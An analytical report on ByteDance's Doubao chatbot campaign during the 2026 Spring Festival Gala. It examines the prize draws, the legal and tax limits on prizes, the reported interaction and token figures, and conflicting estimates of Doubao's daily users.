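ByteDance was the last of the four companies to announce a holiday giveaway. On Tuesday 10 February, six days before the gala, it promised viewers more than 100,000 technology gifts and cash red packets of up to 8,888 yuan ($1,288). By then, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had each been giving out money or vouchers for four days to two weeks. Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) presented the announcement as a late entry into their contest.

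Doubao had already regained some of the places it had lost in Apple's chart of free apps. By the day of the announcement it was second, behind Qwen, and Yuanbao had dropped to sixth, according to the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article. Nobody had yet won a Doubao prize, so the draws can't explain that recovery. Yuanbao's fall after WeChat restricted its links probably explains part of it.

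The campaign's page in the app, "Doubao Celebrates New Year", opened on 10 February. For the first three days people could use it to make New Year portraits, avatars, greeting cards and videos, or to get a greeting in a celebrity's voice. GMT8 Press' *officially joins the Spring Festival AI Red Packet War!* describes two later prize draws, one for cash that began at 8 p.m. on Friday 13 February and one for cash and devices during the gala on Monday 16 February.

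### Small sums of cash

To take part in the first stage, users opened the campaign page and made something with one of its AI features, such as a portrait or a video greeting. This gave them a chance to win cash that they could withdraw.

Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan* reported the day after the draw opened that most users were getting between 0.1 and 8.88 yuan, and that 1.66 and 1.88 yuan were common. A few people posted screenshots of 66.6 or 88.8 yuan. The odd amounts contain sixes and eights because Chinese speakers associate six with things going smoothly and eight with getting rich. This makes a packet of 1.88 yuan (about 27 US cents) more festive than one of 2 yuan.

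People seem to have often won less than 2 yuan, at least in the first stage. But the amounts come from people who chose to post about their winnings, and people who won nothing had less reason to post. Deep News does not give an average or the share of entries that won. It says only that the chance of winning the top prize of 8,888 yuan was extremely low.

ByteDance does not seem to have announced a total for the cash, although its three rivals all advertised theirs. The total need not have been large. For example, 100 million packets averaging 2 yuan would have cost 200 million yuan, a fifth of what Tencent had promised through Yuanbao. Doubao's advertising gave more prominence to the robots than to the cash, and Deep News contrasted its gadgets with the "real money" that the other companies were handing out, although Doubao was giving away money too.

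### Three rounds on gala night

Doubao held three rounds of draws during the gala. In each, users could open a virtual "lucky bag" that might contain a device or cash. Neither Deep News nor GMT8 Press reports whether one account could win in more than one round.

Accounts also differ on what viewers had to do for a bag. GMT8 Press's summary of the rules, published before the draws, mentions only tapping on the campaign page. On 17 February, the day after the gala, GMT8 Press reported that viewers had to generate images or text with Doubao's models before they could receive anything. Both accounts could be right if making a picture or a greeting earned the user a bag to tap on. The later article also fits how the first stage worked, so viewers most likely had to complete an AI task to enter.

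The device prizes covered 17 products. Press reports name nine of them, counting two cars:

- humanoid robots from Unitree and robots from Noetix
- robot dogs from Magiclab
- 3D printers from Bambu Lab
- drones from DJI
- smartwatches from Xiaomi
- rice cookers from Supor
- the use of an Audi E5 Sportback or a Mercedes-Benz CLA

Some reports mistranslate the makers' names. The English version of Wallstreetcn's report on the announcement calls Noetix "Songling Power" and Magiclab "Magic Atom", from their Chinese names. GMT8 Press's headline lists robots from Siasun, a different Chinese company, apparently because its software put that name wherever the original mentioned a Unitree or Noetix robot. With the names corrected, three of the four robot makers that had partnerships with the gala also had products in the draw, so viewers could watch a company's robots perform and then try to win one.

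The prizes suited the season. Xinhua's *Tech gadgets become new must-haves for Chinese New Year* (2026) described families, helped by government subsidies, giving drones and smart glasses instead of the traditional health supplements and delicacies. One man at Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market had bought three drones for relatives back home.

ByteDance did not publicise how many of each product it was giving away, so users could not tell from the news coverage whether most of the 100,000 prizes were robots or rice cookers. The coverage also left out age limits, identity checks and how winners would claim a prize. Rules inside the app may have covered some of this.

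### How the prizes used the Doubao large model

According to ByteDance, every device in the draw worked with the Doubao large model. The reports give the most detail about the Unitree robot, which used three kinds of Doubao model to hold a spoken conversation: a language model to generate replies, a speech model to say them in a natural tone, and a vision model to interpret images from its cameras. Separate systems keep the robot upright, and none of the reports credits Doubao with those.

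The two cars had voice assistants that ran on the Doubao model, according to the summary attached to Caixin's article. A driver can ask such an assistant for directions or a change of temperature in ordinary language. The car typically sends the request over the internet to a data centre, where the model interprets it, and then acts on the reply. Household devices can work the same way, so even a rice cooker can use a large AI model without a powerful chip of its own.

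It is less clear what the model did in the rice cookers, printers and drones. ByteDance said the model was integrated into all the gifts. GMT8 Press made the weaker claim that the products came from customers of the model. A manufacturer could be a customer because it used Doubao to answer questions in its support app, without putting any AI in the product. The weaker claim is easier to believe of all 17 products, though ByteDance's may also be true.

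### The cars were on loan

Several English-language reports gave the impression that Doubao was giving away cars. The Information listed electric cars among the "tech gifts", Jones included electric vehicles among the possible winnings, and Semafor later reported that the technology companies "gave away cars".

The prize was the right to use a car, which means a winner can drive it for a time but can't sell it and has to give it back. Wallstreetcn and GMT8 Press described the prize that way on the day of the announcement. The summary attached to Caixin's article does too, although the article's opening paragraphs refer only to "cars". Neither the number of cars nor how long winners could keep them is public. Reports refer to "two electric cars", which could mean two vehicles or several of each of the two models.

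Chinese law probably explains why ByteDance did not offer the cars outright. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids promotional draws with a top prize worth more than 50,000 yuan. The top prize in Taobao's 2020 gala raffle was worth 49,999. A new Audi E5 Sportback or electric CLA costs several times the limit, but the right to use one for a limited period could be worth less than 50,000 yuan. If ByteDance kept to the limit, the loan can't have lasted for most of the car's life.

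Winning a car outright would also have brought a large tax bill. A 2019 notice from China's finance ministry and tax administration classes gifts that companies hand out at random in advertising, including online red packets, as incidental income, on which the recipient owes 20% income tax. A 2011 circular had already set the tax on such gifts at 20% of their full value and made the company responsible for withholding it. The winner of a car worth 250,000 yuan would therefore owe 50,000 yuan, and might have to sell the car to pay.

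The 2011 circular counts services as gifts, so the use of a car would presumably be taxable too, but on a much smaller value. The tax on the top cash prize of 8,888 yuan would be about 1,778 yuan. Some companies pay the tax for their winners, but it is unclear whether ByteDance did.

### The odds of winning a device

QuestMobile estimated that 144.5 million people used Doubao on the day of the gala. If all of them had entered with an equal chance, there would have been one device for every 1,445 users, given 100,000 devices, so each user's chance would have been about 0.07%. A family of ten who all entered would have had roughly one chance in 145 of winning a device.

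That chance is for the whole night. If ByteDance split the devices evenly between the three rounds, a user who entered only one round had about a one in 4,300 chance.

The real odds were probably somewhat better, because not everyone who used Doubao that day entered the draw. If 70 million people had entered, the chance of winning would have been one in 700. ByteDance also promised "more than" 100,000 gifts, although the actual number was probably not much higher. But some people probably entered from several accounts, which would have reduced the chances of people with only one.

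The prize total is also somewhat ambiguous. Xinhua and The Information both use the figure of 100,000 for the gifts alone, but Wallstreetcn's phrase, "more than 100,000 tech gifts and cash red packets", could mean gifts and packets combined. The first reading is more likely, because 100,000 packets of a few yuan each would have been a negligible giveaway for an audience of this size.

Most people who thought about the draw presumably had the robots in mind, but the chance of winning one was much smaller. If 1,000 of the prizes had been humanoid robots, a user would have had about a one in 144,500 chance of winning one. The actual number of robots could be much higher or lower.

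### Morgan Stanley's 1.5 billion yuan

The only published estimate of the prizes' value comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), which summarises the bank's report, values the prizes at about 1.5 billion yuan and says ByteDance spent far more than that on the whole campaign.

Morgan Stanley's figure of 1.5 billion yuan for 100,000 prizes would mean an average of 15,000 yuan ($2,170) each, which is a lot for a collection that included rice cookers and watches. As a rough comparison, Xinhua's article says people bought more than 15 million home appliances and digital products through the government's subsidy programme in January 2026, for nearly 59 billion yuan. Those products cost about 3,900 yuan each on average, so the average Doubao prize would be almost four times as expensive.

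Expensive prizes could have raised the average this far only if there were many of them. If 90,000 of the devices were worth 3,900 yuan each, or 351 million yuan altogether, the other 10,000 would have to be worth about 115,000 yuan each to bring the total to 1.5 billion. That is more than twice the legal limit of 50,000 yuan for a prize. With every expensive prize at the limit, ByteDance would have needed about 24,000 of them. Robots are the only obvious candidates, and 24,000 would have been an enormous order for what was still a small industry.

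A translation error could explain the figure. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, so a translator can easily end up with ten times the right number, as happened with Baidu's and Tencent's budgets in iTiger's article. If the true value were 150 million yuan, the average prize would be worth 1,500 yuan, which sounds reasonable for a watch or a small appliance.

But Morgan Stanley appears to have written 1.5 billion, because the larger number fits its other estimates. Wallstreetcn's article also gives more than 5 billion yuan for Alibaba, 1 billion for Tencent and 500 million for Baidu. With 1.5 billion for ByteDance, these add up to at least 8 billion, which matches the bank's view that total spending had probably exceeded 8 billion. The bank's dollar total, which Michigan Public also reported, is close to 8 billion yuan. With only 150 million yuan for ByteDance, the four estimates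 would add up to about $960 million.

The bank may have multiplied the number of prizes by an assumed price that was too high, or included some of the cash. Wallstreetcn does not describe the bank's method. A draw with 5,000 prizes worth 50,000 yuan each and 95,000 worth 3,900 yuan each would have been worth about 620 million yuan, and that assumes a large number of robots. Until someone publishes how many of each device there were, 1.5 billion yuan is best treated as a high estimate.

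ByteDance may have paid less for the prizes than they were worth. It could have bought them at wholesale prices, and manufacturers had good reason to discount their products or give some away in return for publicity around the country's most-watched show. When WeChat gave out red packets in 2015, other companies supplied the prize money for the same reason. ByteDance's arrangements with the manufacturers are not public.

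### Why not simply pay people?

If ByteDance had divided 1.5 billion yuan equally among the day's 144.5 million users, each would have received a little over 10 yuan. With the lower value of 620 million yuan, each would have received about 4 yuan. Both amounts are more than many people won in the first-stage cash draw, but less than half the value of a 25-yuan Qwen voucher.

The robot and cash draws together probably attracted more attention than the same money would have as a flat payment of ten yuan to everyone, though the flat payment would have been fairer. Families could talk about the robots while watching the show, and people tend to give too much weight to a very small chance of a big prize. The cash draw gave people a good chance of seeing somebody nearby win something, which the robots could not. ByteDance has published no test comparing the draws with a flat payment.

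ByteDance required users to complete an AI task to enter the draws, which also introduced them to the product in a way that a plain payment would not have. Someone who had never used a chatbot had to get one to make a picture or greeting, which they might want to send to relatives anyway. This was a better introduction than forwarding a link, which was how Yuanbao's users earned extra draws. But it cost ByteDance more, because each picture used computing power whether or not the user won.

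The task still did less to keep users than linking a bank card to WeChat had done in 2015. A New Year portrait is useful for about a week. Making one may show newcomers that Doubao can create pictures, but it shows them little of what else the app can do and gives them no particular reason to open it again in March.

The devices, unlike cash, also advertised Volcano Engine's business. According to ByteDance, the Doubao large model was processing 63 trillion tokens a day by the end of 2025, and more than 100 business customers had each used over a trillion tokens in total.

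A ByteDance employee told GMT8 Press that the company wanted to create "a collective memory about AI and technology", while many others saw the holiday simply as a chance to grow. The two aims are hard to separate, because the prizes were memorable and people had to open Doubao to win one.

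## Gala night, 16 February

The gala started at 8 p.m. and ran past midnight. Doubao appeared in the presenters' announcements, a comedy sketch and text beneath the live stream.

### How the broadcast sent viewers to the app

The presenters promoted Doubao most directly. Throughout the evening they asked viewers to open it and make a greeting or a profile picture, and they announced the rounds of interaction. There were three rounds of prize draws, so viewers who ignored one invitation would soon get another.

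The sketch, "Grandma's Favorite", was less direct. Stock News' *AI Takes Center Stage at Horse Year Gala with "Doubao" Cameo* (2026) describes a grandson arriving to visit his grandmother. Instead of greeting him, she takes a picture with her phone and asks it a question, which Doubao answers. The joke doubled as a demonstration for older viewers, since a grandmother was using the chatbot and only had to point her phone and talk.

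Cheng describes what appears to be the same sketch, in which the veteran comedian Cai Ming also had a robot grandson that did backflips. The robot joked about whether she would save it or her human grandson first if both fell into a river. According to Stock News, the robots in the show used the Doubao model to understand and produce language. Neither article says whether the robot improvised any of its lines, but in a live comedy sketch it most likely followed a script.

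People who watched online saw more of Doubao. A feature called "Doubao Interpretation" ran below the live stream and explained some of the performances as they happened, including the symbolism of the fish swimming beside the performers in a segment from Yibin, in Sichuan province. Doubao's speech-recognition model also produced live subtitles for the stream on Douyin. According to the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's article, Doubao translated lyrics too, which would have been useful because the singers included John Legend, Hélène Rollès and Westlife.

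Dao Insights' *ByteDance turns Spring Festival Gala into AI showcase with Doubao surge* compared the result to a "second-screen activation", meaning people watched the show on one screen and responded on another. This suited families watching television with phones in their hands, but someone streaming the gala on a phone had to leave the show, at least briefly, to use the app.

Other apps also competed for viewers' attention during the gala. RedNote ran three rounds of its own giveaway during the live stream, and Bilibili let viewers post comments over the video. Two days earlier, during Henan's regional gala, Qwen had explained the performances much as ByteDance did, with notes in a corner of the screen on the meaning of peonies and the origins of cuju, an ancient Chinese ball game.

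### The 1.9 billion interactions

ByteDance reported 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao, more than 50 million profile pictures with a New Year theme and more than 100 million greetings. Cheng notes that these totals have not been independently verified.

Accounts differ on the period these figures cover. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column by Li, a lawyer in Beijing, attributes all three to the "almost five-hour broadcast". Cheng attributes the 1.9 billion to Lunar New Year's Eve, which could mean the whole day. Cheng attributes the avatars and greetings to the holiday campaign, whose first phase had begun three days earlier. Caixin Global's summary dates the avatars and greetings to New Year's Eve.

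It is safer to read the interaction total as covering the whole day, because a writer is more likely to mistake a total for the day of the gala for a total for the gala itself than the reverse. The difference matters because Doubao already had many users. If 100 million people each ask a chatbot five questions on an ordinary day, they produce 500 million interactions without a gala.

An even bigger problem is that none of the coverage gives ByteDance's own definition of what the 1.9 billion counts. Particle.news' *Doubao Tops 100 Million Holiday Users*, a machine-written digest of news coverage, describes the figure as "AI queries". According to Dao Insights, it includes everything from tapping prompts to generating responses.

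QuestMobile estimates that 144.5 million people used Doubao that day, so the total comes to about 13 interactions per person. A viewer who asked for two greetings, made an avatar, opened three of the campaign's lucky bags and asked Doubao who was singing would have taken seven actions, only four of which need an AI model. If ByteDance also counted taps on menus and buttons, the same viewer could easily reach 13.

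The avatars and greetings total about 150 million, or 8% of the interactions. Even if each one took three attempts, they would account for less than a quarter. The rest would have to be ordinary questions, taps and perhaps the lucky bags. If everyone who used the app had opened one bag in each round, for example, the bags would have added about 430 million interactions.

The 1.9 billion figure is therefore a reasonable sign of how busy the app was, but not of how many times people used AI. The avatars and greetings are a better measure of that, because users had to get the model to make them. They average about one per user. Some people probably made dozens to send to different relatives, so many others must have made none.

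### Paying a red packet and making a picture

Each red packet needs only a small database operation, but it is hard to do millions of them within a few seconds without paying anyone twice or going over budget.

Making a picture takes much more arithmetic. An image generator typically starts with random noise and refines it in steps, each time passing the unfinished picture through a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. A written greeting takes less computation, but a language model still has to do new calculations for each token it produces.

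By the Volcano Engine executive's estimates, the gap is 100,000 times or more, while Cheng wrote of "millions". Both could be right, because TOPS measures the speed of calculation, and the total work also depends on how long a request lasts. If a picture needs ten TOPS for five seconds and a red packet needs 0.0001 TOPS for a tenth of a second, the picture takes five million times as many operations. Cheng gives no durations, so the published numbers support a gap of at most 100,000 times.

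### Douyin's gala in 2021

ByteDance had already run a red-packet giveaway at the 2021 gala. Its app Douyin gave away 1.2 billion yuan ($186 million), and viewers drew the packets in the app when the presenters told them to, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese TikTok to Sponsor New Year Gala*. An industry insider told Stock News that Doubao's part in the 2026 show resembled that campaign.

Douyin's users made 70.3 billion red-packet interactions that night, according to Pandaily and to Zhang and Xing. English summaries of the company's technical accounts sometimes give a figure ten times as large. Volcano Engine's *How Douyin Handled 70B Red Packet Interactions in 27 Days* gives 703 billion in one paragraph and 70.3 billion in another. The larger number would mean more than 1,000 interactions for every person who used Douyin that day.

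Even the correct total comes to more than 100 interactions per user. Dao Insights' *Douyin (Chinese TikTok) reaches peak of 700 million daily users in Q1* put Douyin's users that day at 580 million, or 692 million with two sister apps. The prize money was only about two yuan per user, so people can't have won anything in most of those interactions. ByteDance must have been counting very small actions, such as taps, which is a good reason to be careful with its count for 2026.

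Doubao's night had less than 3% as many interactions as Douyin's in 2021, but it probably required much more computing. If each interaction in 2021 took as much computing as the executive's upper estimate for a red packet, all 70.3 billion would have needed about as much as 700,000 AI pictures. Doubao's users made more than 50 million avatars, over 70 times as many. The comparison is rough because an avatar may take less computing than the visual the executive had in mind, and the red packet estimate leaves out storage and network traffic, which were a large part of the work in 2021.

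ByteDance had 27 days to prepare for that show, compared with a more typical 50, according to Volcano Engine's *ByteDance’s Cloud‑Native Tricks for 703 Billion Festival Red‑Envelope Clicks*. Engineers held three stress tests, sending artificial traffic through the system to see where it would fail. They also practised disaster recovery and ran through the evening's script four times. ByteFE's *ByteDance's Spring Festival Gala Project*, a summary from the company's front-end developers, counts 18 technical rehearsals in all.

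Besides new machines, the company used spare capacity from its other services and computers that had been doing work that could wait, such as training AI models. It had designed its systems so that those computers could switch to serving live users within five minutes. Reusing existing capacity makes sense for a television event because peaks of a few minutes are too short to justify buying thousands of servers. Traffic reached three times its normal level, and the company reported no major outage.

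ByteDance had more time in 2026. The broadcaster announced the partnership on 28 December, 50 days before the gala, and the company presumably knew about it earlier.

### The busiest minute

Doubao's load peaked at 9:46 p.m., after a presenter opened the second round of interaction. In that minute the Doubao large model processed 63.3 billion tokens, according to ByteDance. The timeline in Caixin Global's AI-generated summary dates the peak to 9 February. That must be a mistake, because the timeline also places the peak during the gala, which was on 16 February.

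The model processed about 1.4 times as many tokens in the busiest minute of the gala as in an average minute in late December, if both figures cover the same traffic. The late-December average was 63 trillion tokens a day, or about 44 billion a minute.

That is a small increase for an event on this scale, and the real increase may have been even smaller, because use of the model was growing quickly. National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported on 2 April that the daily average had passed 120 trillion tokens. The same newspaper reported that it had passed 180 trillion by 23 June (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*).

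If use grew at a steady percentage rate between late December and early April, it would have averaged about 88 trillion tokens a day in mid-February, or 61 billion a minute. The peak would then have been only about 3% above the average minute. If the average was more than 91 trillion a day, the peak would have been below the average minute.

There are several ways to explain this. Growth may have been slow until the holiday and fast afterwards, in which case the December average is the better comparison. The rest of the model's work may also have been unusually light that evening. Volcano Engine's customers include most of China's leading securities firms and many of its top universities, which would have had little for an AI model to do on New Year's Eve. (They also include nine of the ten largest smartphone makers, whose users may have been busier than usual.)

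The figure of 63.3 billion tokens might instead cover only the gala's interactive features or the Doubao app. If it covered only the interactive features, adding the ordinary load would bring the whole system's total for that minute to more than 100 billion tokens, at least twice its average. Cheng and Li both describe the figure as the load on Doubao's models, without limiting it to the gala. That makes it more likely that the figure includes business customers, but their wording is too loose to be sure.

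If it does include them, and the December average still held in February, the peak was about 19.5 billion tokens above an average minute. If a typical request used 1,000 tokens, counting the instructions and the answer, that would be enough for nearly 20 million extra requests in one minute. The true number depends on how long the requests were and how much ordinary business traffic had stopped for the holiday.

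Tokens may also be a poor measure of the night's heaviest work. Companies count image generation in tokens differently, and it is unclear whether ByteDance included it in this figure. If it did not, the peak figure omits the avatars, which probably needed more computing power than anything else viewers asked for.

### How ByteDance coped with the load

Ark, Volcano Engine's platform for running AI models, handled the requests from the app. Stock News reported that the main challenge was peak demand for computing power, but did not say how much capacity ByteDance had reserved or where it came from. ByteDance does not seem to have published anything about 2026 as detailed as its accounts of 2021.

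ByteDance could have borrowed machines in the same way, though this is harder for AI than for red packets. Almost any server can record a payment, but a large model needs specialised chips with enough memory to hold it. ByteDance's training computers have such chips, so pausing some of the training for an evening would have freed a lot of capacity and delayed the next model slightly.

ByteDance could also reduce the load by giving simple requests to a smaller model, limiting the number of pictures each person could make, or preparing popular designs in advance and changing only the face or name. The accounts don't show whether it did any of this. According to Deep News, the campaign's first phase began on 13 February, so the engineers had three days to see which features people liked and how much computing each one used.

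The aiproem newsletter described the gala as a test of ByteDance's infrastructure as much as of its models. The company appears to have passed. Cheng, Li, Stock News and Dao Insights mention no outage, and a widespread failure during the country's most-watched show would have been hard to hide. By contrast, Yuanbao had failed briefly on 2 February, and Qwen's campaign page had stopped loading for some users on 6 February.

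Shorter delays would have been much easier to miss, because these accounts rely heavily on ByteDance's own figures, which do not include how long people waited for a picture or how many requests failed. A viewer who gave up on a slow avatar at 9:46 p.m. could still have added several interactions to the total.

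## How far Doubao's daily users grew

ByteDance's totals for gala night did not include the number of people who used Doubao. Estimates come from outside tracking firms, which disagree mostly about how many daily users Doubao had at the start. AICPB's data imply that its daily users quadrupled in about two weeks. QuestMobile's data show a rise of about 70%, which fits much better with what was known about the app before the holiday.

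### The published estimates

Doubao passed 100 million daily users on 16 February, about four times its level early in the month, according to AICPB figures that Pan and Goh reported on 25 February. Their article gives no starting figure, but AICPB's was presumably about 25 million, or somewhat higher if the peak was well above 100 million.

Doubao grew from about 84 million daily users on 10 February to 144.5 million on 16 February, an increase of about 72%, according to QuestMobile. The QuestMobile figures used here come mainly from a Morgan Stanley report that Wallstreetcn summarised.

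Other QuestMobile figures support that starting level. Reuters reported that Qwen had 58 million users on 6 February, 23 million fewer than Doubao, which puts Doubao at about 81 million. The AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) gives 78.7 million for Doubao on 7 February. It doesn't name a tracker, but its Qwen figure for that day matches QuestMobile's, so the Doubao figure probably comes from there too. Shi and Guo (2026), in *Monthly App Tracker*, a research note for the bank Nomura, reported that Doubao gained 21.3 million daily users in February to reach 95.8 million, which means it had about 74.5 million in January.

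Two more trackers covered the holiday but gave no starting figure for Doubao. Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026) put Doubao at 100 million daily users on New Year's Eve. ("Tofu buns" refers to Doubao, whose name means "bean-paste bun.") MoonFox ranked Doubao first and Yuanbao second, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026). The article gives no daily user figure for Doubao.

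TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) summarised an earlier report from ByteDance insiders that Doubao had passed 100 million daily active users in December.

| Date | Doubao's users | Origin of the figure | Reported by | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 100 million daily | ByteDance insiders | TechNode | None given |
| January 2026 | About 74.5 million daily (calculated) | QuestMobile | Shi and Guo | None given |
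| 6 February | About 81 million daily (calculated) | QuestMobile | Reuters | None given |
| 7 February | 78.7 million daily | Probably QuestMobile | Caixin Global | None given |
| 10 February | About 84 million daily | QuestMobile | Wallstreetcn | None given |
| 16 February | 144.5 million daily | QuestMobile | Wallstreetcn | 84 million on 10 February |
| 16 February | Over 100 million daily | AICPB | Pan and Goh | About 25 million in early February (calculated) |
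| 16 February | 100 million daily | Diandian | Diandian Data | None given |
| 16–22 February | 253 million weekly | QuestMobile | Wallstreetcn | Average of 179 million for the year to date |
| All of February | 95.8 million daily | QuestMobile | Shi and Guo | 74.5 million in January |
| Holiday period | First among chatbots | MoonFox | Nikkei Asia | None given |

The three figures for 16 February are consistent, since 144.5 million is "over 100 million". But QuestMobile's figure for early February is more than three times AICPB's.

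### How tracking firms count users

Tracking firms estimate use from samples of phones or from app-store data.

One way to estimate daily users is with a panel, a group of people who let software record which apps they open. Suppose a firm monitors 100,000 phones and scales up to China's 1.28 billion smartphone users, so that each phone represents 12,800 people. If 6,560 of the phones open Doubao on one day and 11,290 on another, the firm reports about 84 million users and then 144.5 million. Chance alone would rarely move either number by more than about 3 million. A panel that doesn't resemble the population is a bigger problem. If it had too few older people in villages, it would miss many of those who first came across Doubao through the gala.

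Other firms get data through software they supply to app developers, such as a tool for sending notifications. The tool runs inside many apps and can report activity on each phone to its maker. 每日互动's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of a Chinese data company, describes its developer services as a business in which growth and data collection reinforce each other. This method can reach far more phones than a panel, but only phones that have an app containing the tool.

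App-store data are a poor guide to daily use because they show downloads, and people download apps and forget them. The data are also incomplete in China, where Google's store is unavailable and Android users get their apps from many others, and these gaps can greatly affect totals. *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (Zhang, 2024) reports that in 2024 the tracker Sensor Tower put Doubao at about 4 million monthly users on Apple devices alone, while ByteDance counted 26 million on phones and computers.

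Firms also differ over what counts as using a chatbot. iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) combines use of a company's app, its website and individuals' direct connections to its models. QuestMobile reports stand-alone AI apps separately from plug-ins and phone makers' built-in AI, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). Someone who uses Doubao only inside Douyin may not appear in a count of the Doubao app.

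AICPB's method is the hardest to assess. Chow describes the firm, founded by Li Bangzhu, as a tracker of AI products' popularity. Pan and Goh call its data a private survey and don't explain how the firm counts users. Backlinko, a marketing website, credits AICPB for a table that lists Kimi at 23.47 million users, which may be a rough estimate despite the two decimal places.

### Why 25 million is probably too low

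If Doubao had over 100 million daily users in December and 25 million in early February, it lost three-quarters of them in about six weeks. None of the coverage mentions such a collapse, which would have been big news during a contest for chatbot users. The insiders may have exaggerated the December figure, but they would have had to exaggerate it greatly for 25 million to be a normal day.

The weekly figures also make 25 million daily users unlikely. QuestMobile estimated that Doubao had 155 million weekly users in late December. With 25 million daily users, the average weekly user would have opened Doubao on only 1.1 days a week, barely above the minimum of one. With 80 million, the average would be 3.6 days, which is more believable for the country's most popular chatbot. This check relies on QuestMobile's own weekly estimate, so it can't rule out that QuestMobile's figures were too high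 throughout.

A narrower count, such as one of iPhones only, does not seem to explain a figure of 25 million if the real total that day was 84 million. A count that captured 25 in every 84 users would have shown about 43 million on gala night, 16 February, rather than over 100 million. AICPB also doesn't seem to have counted low in general, since its early-February figure for Yuanbao, 20 million, was nearly three times QuestMobile's January figure.

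AICPB may have taken the peaks from company announcements and the earlier levels from its own estimates. This is only a guess, but its peak for Yuanbao, 50 million, is close to the number Tencent announced. Mixing the two sources could make a modest rise look fourfold.

The match with Tencent's own count could also support AICPB's figures, because QuestMobile put Yuanbao's peak at only 40.5 million, about a fifth below that count. QuestMobile may have undercounted Doubao as well. If it missed the same share of users on both days, the real increase in users would be larger but the multiple would be the same. If it mostly missed new users, the multiple would be higher than 1.7. For example, if it counted only two-thirds of the additional users, the real increase would have been about 91 million and the multiple about 2.1.

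A fourfold rise is very hard to reconcile with these figures. Starting from 84 million, it would mean 336 million people using Doubao in one day. That is more than QuestMobile's total for the whole week, and slightly more than the average audience the broadcaster claimed for the gala.

So the better-supported multiple is 1.7, or between 1.8 and 1.9 if the starting point is 7 February or the January average. It compares the number of people using Doubao on single days, and many of them had used it before. Weekly users rose by only 41%, from an average of 179 million to 253 million. On 10 February, roughly 95 million of Doubao's typical weekly users did not open it, so the gala could bring back a large group of occasional users.

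### Whether Doubao had passed 100 million before

If the insiders were right, Doubao had already passed 100 million daily users by December. Pan and Goh do not say that it first did so on 16 February, though their wording could easily be read that way.

QuestMobile's numbers are also hard to reconcile with that report, because 100 million is about a third more than its figure for January. The most likely reason is that ByteDance counted more kinds of use. Its 2024 figure of 26 million included people using Doubao on computers, and an internal total might also include people who reached Doubao through Douyin. The December report could also refer to Doubao's best day, while QuestMobile's January figure is presumably an average.

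By ByteDance's own count, Doubao had most likely passed 100 million daily users about two months before the gala. By QuestMobile's count, it probably first did so in the week of the gala, either on the night itself or in the few days before.

### The days before and after the gala

Pan and Goh wrote that the gala partnership "likely helped". A single peak on the day of the show doesn't support a much stronger claim, because other events between QuestMobile's readings of 10 and 16 February may also have raised usage. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on the 12th, began its cash draw on the 13th and released Doubao 2.0 on the 14th, and then the holiday began.

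The increase of 60 million daily users was probably measured over six days, from 10 to 16 February. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) says it happened "in a single day", which would leave little for the other causes to explain. But that article is a second summary of the Morgan Stanley report, and the first summary dates the lower figure to 10 February. QuestMobile's daily numbers for 11 to 15 February do not appear to be public.

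The February average allows a rough estimate of daily users on the days with missing figures. An average of 95.8 million over 28 days gives a total of about 2,680 million, counting each person once per day. If Doubao averaged 80 million daily users from 1 to 10 February, those days account for 800 million of the total, and gala day accounts for another 144.5 million. The remaining 17 days, before and after the gala, would then have averaged about 102 million.

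So Doubao had some 42 million more daily users on gala day than on the other days after 10 February, and about 18 million more on those other days than on 10 February itself. The first number roughly measures the spike, and the second a broader rise that one evening of television cannot fully explain. Part of the 18 million is growth that was already under way. Doubao gained 3 million users between 6 and 10 February, or about 5 million counting from 7 February. At those rates it would have gained another 4 to 11 million by the 16th without any special event.

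Download charts suggest that Doubao's growth came from the gala rather than from events in the days before it. According to Diandian, Qwen topped Apple's free chart from 6 to 13 February, and Ant Group's health chatbot Afu had more iPhone downloads than Doubao between 13 and 17 February. Caixin Global reported that Doubao was still third in the chart on the 17th, behind Afu and Yuanbao. Deep News' *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival* (2026) reported that Doubao had taken first place by about 23 February. If the cash draw or Seedance 2.0 had prompted a rush of installs, Doubao should have reached the top sooner.

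The same data suggest that most of the gala-day increase came from people who already had the app. Diandian counted 4.44 million iPhone downloads of Afu over the whole holiday period. If Afu was ahead of Doubao on all five days, Doubao had fewer than that. Even if only one in five Doubao downloads was on an iPhone, its total would be below about 22 million, compared with 60.5 million extra users. This limit is approximate because the machine-translated article is vague about whether Afu led every day.

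### Seedance 2.0 and Doubao 2.0

Seedance 2.0 drew the most enthusiasm of ByteDance's February releases. It went viral on Chinese social media, and Elon Musk praised it on X. Diandian attributes Doubao's continued growth after the holiday to Seedance 2.0 and says the app's daily downloads reached new highs.

There are reasons to doubt that it brought in tens of millions of people. ByteDance put the model into Jimeng, its separate app for making pictures and video, which should have benefited at least as much as Doubao did. Shi and Guo, using Sensor Tower's data, found that Jimeng's revenue in February was 270% higher than a year earlier, but its monthly users rose by only 3% from January. The model seems to have persuaded people who make videos to pay, without drawing a mass audience to the app. (Many of Jimeng's customers use its website, which these figures leave out.)

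Online attention was also a poor measure of how much people used each chatbot. Deep News counted 190 trending topics about Qwen on the social network Weibo between 1 and 18 February and only 42 about Doubao's part in the gala, though it added that Seedance brought Doubao a lot of extra attention.

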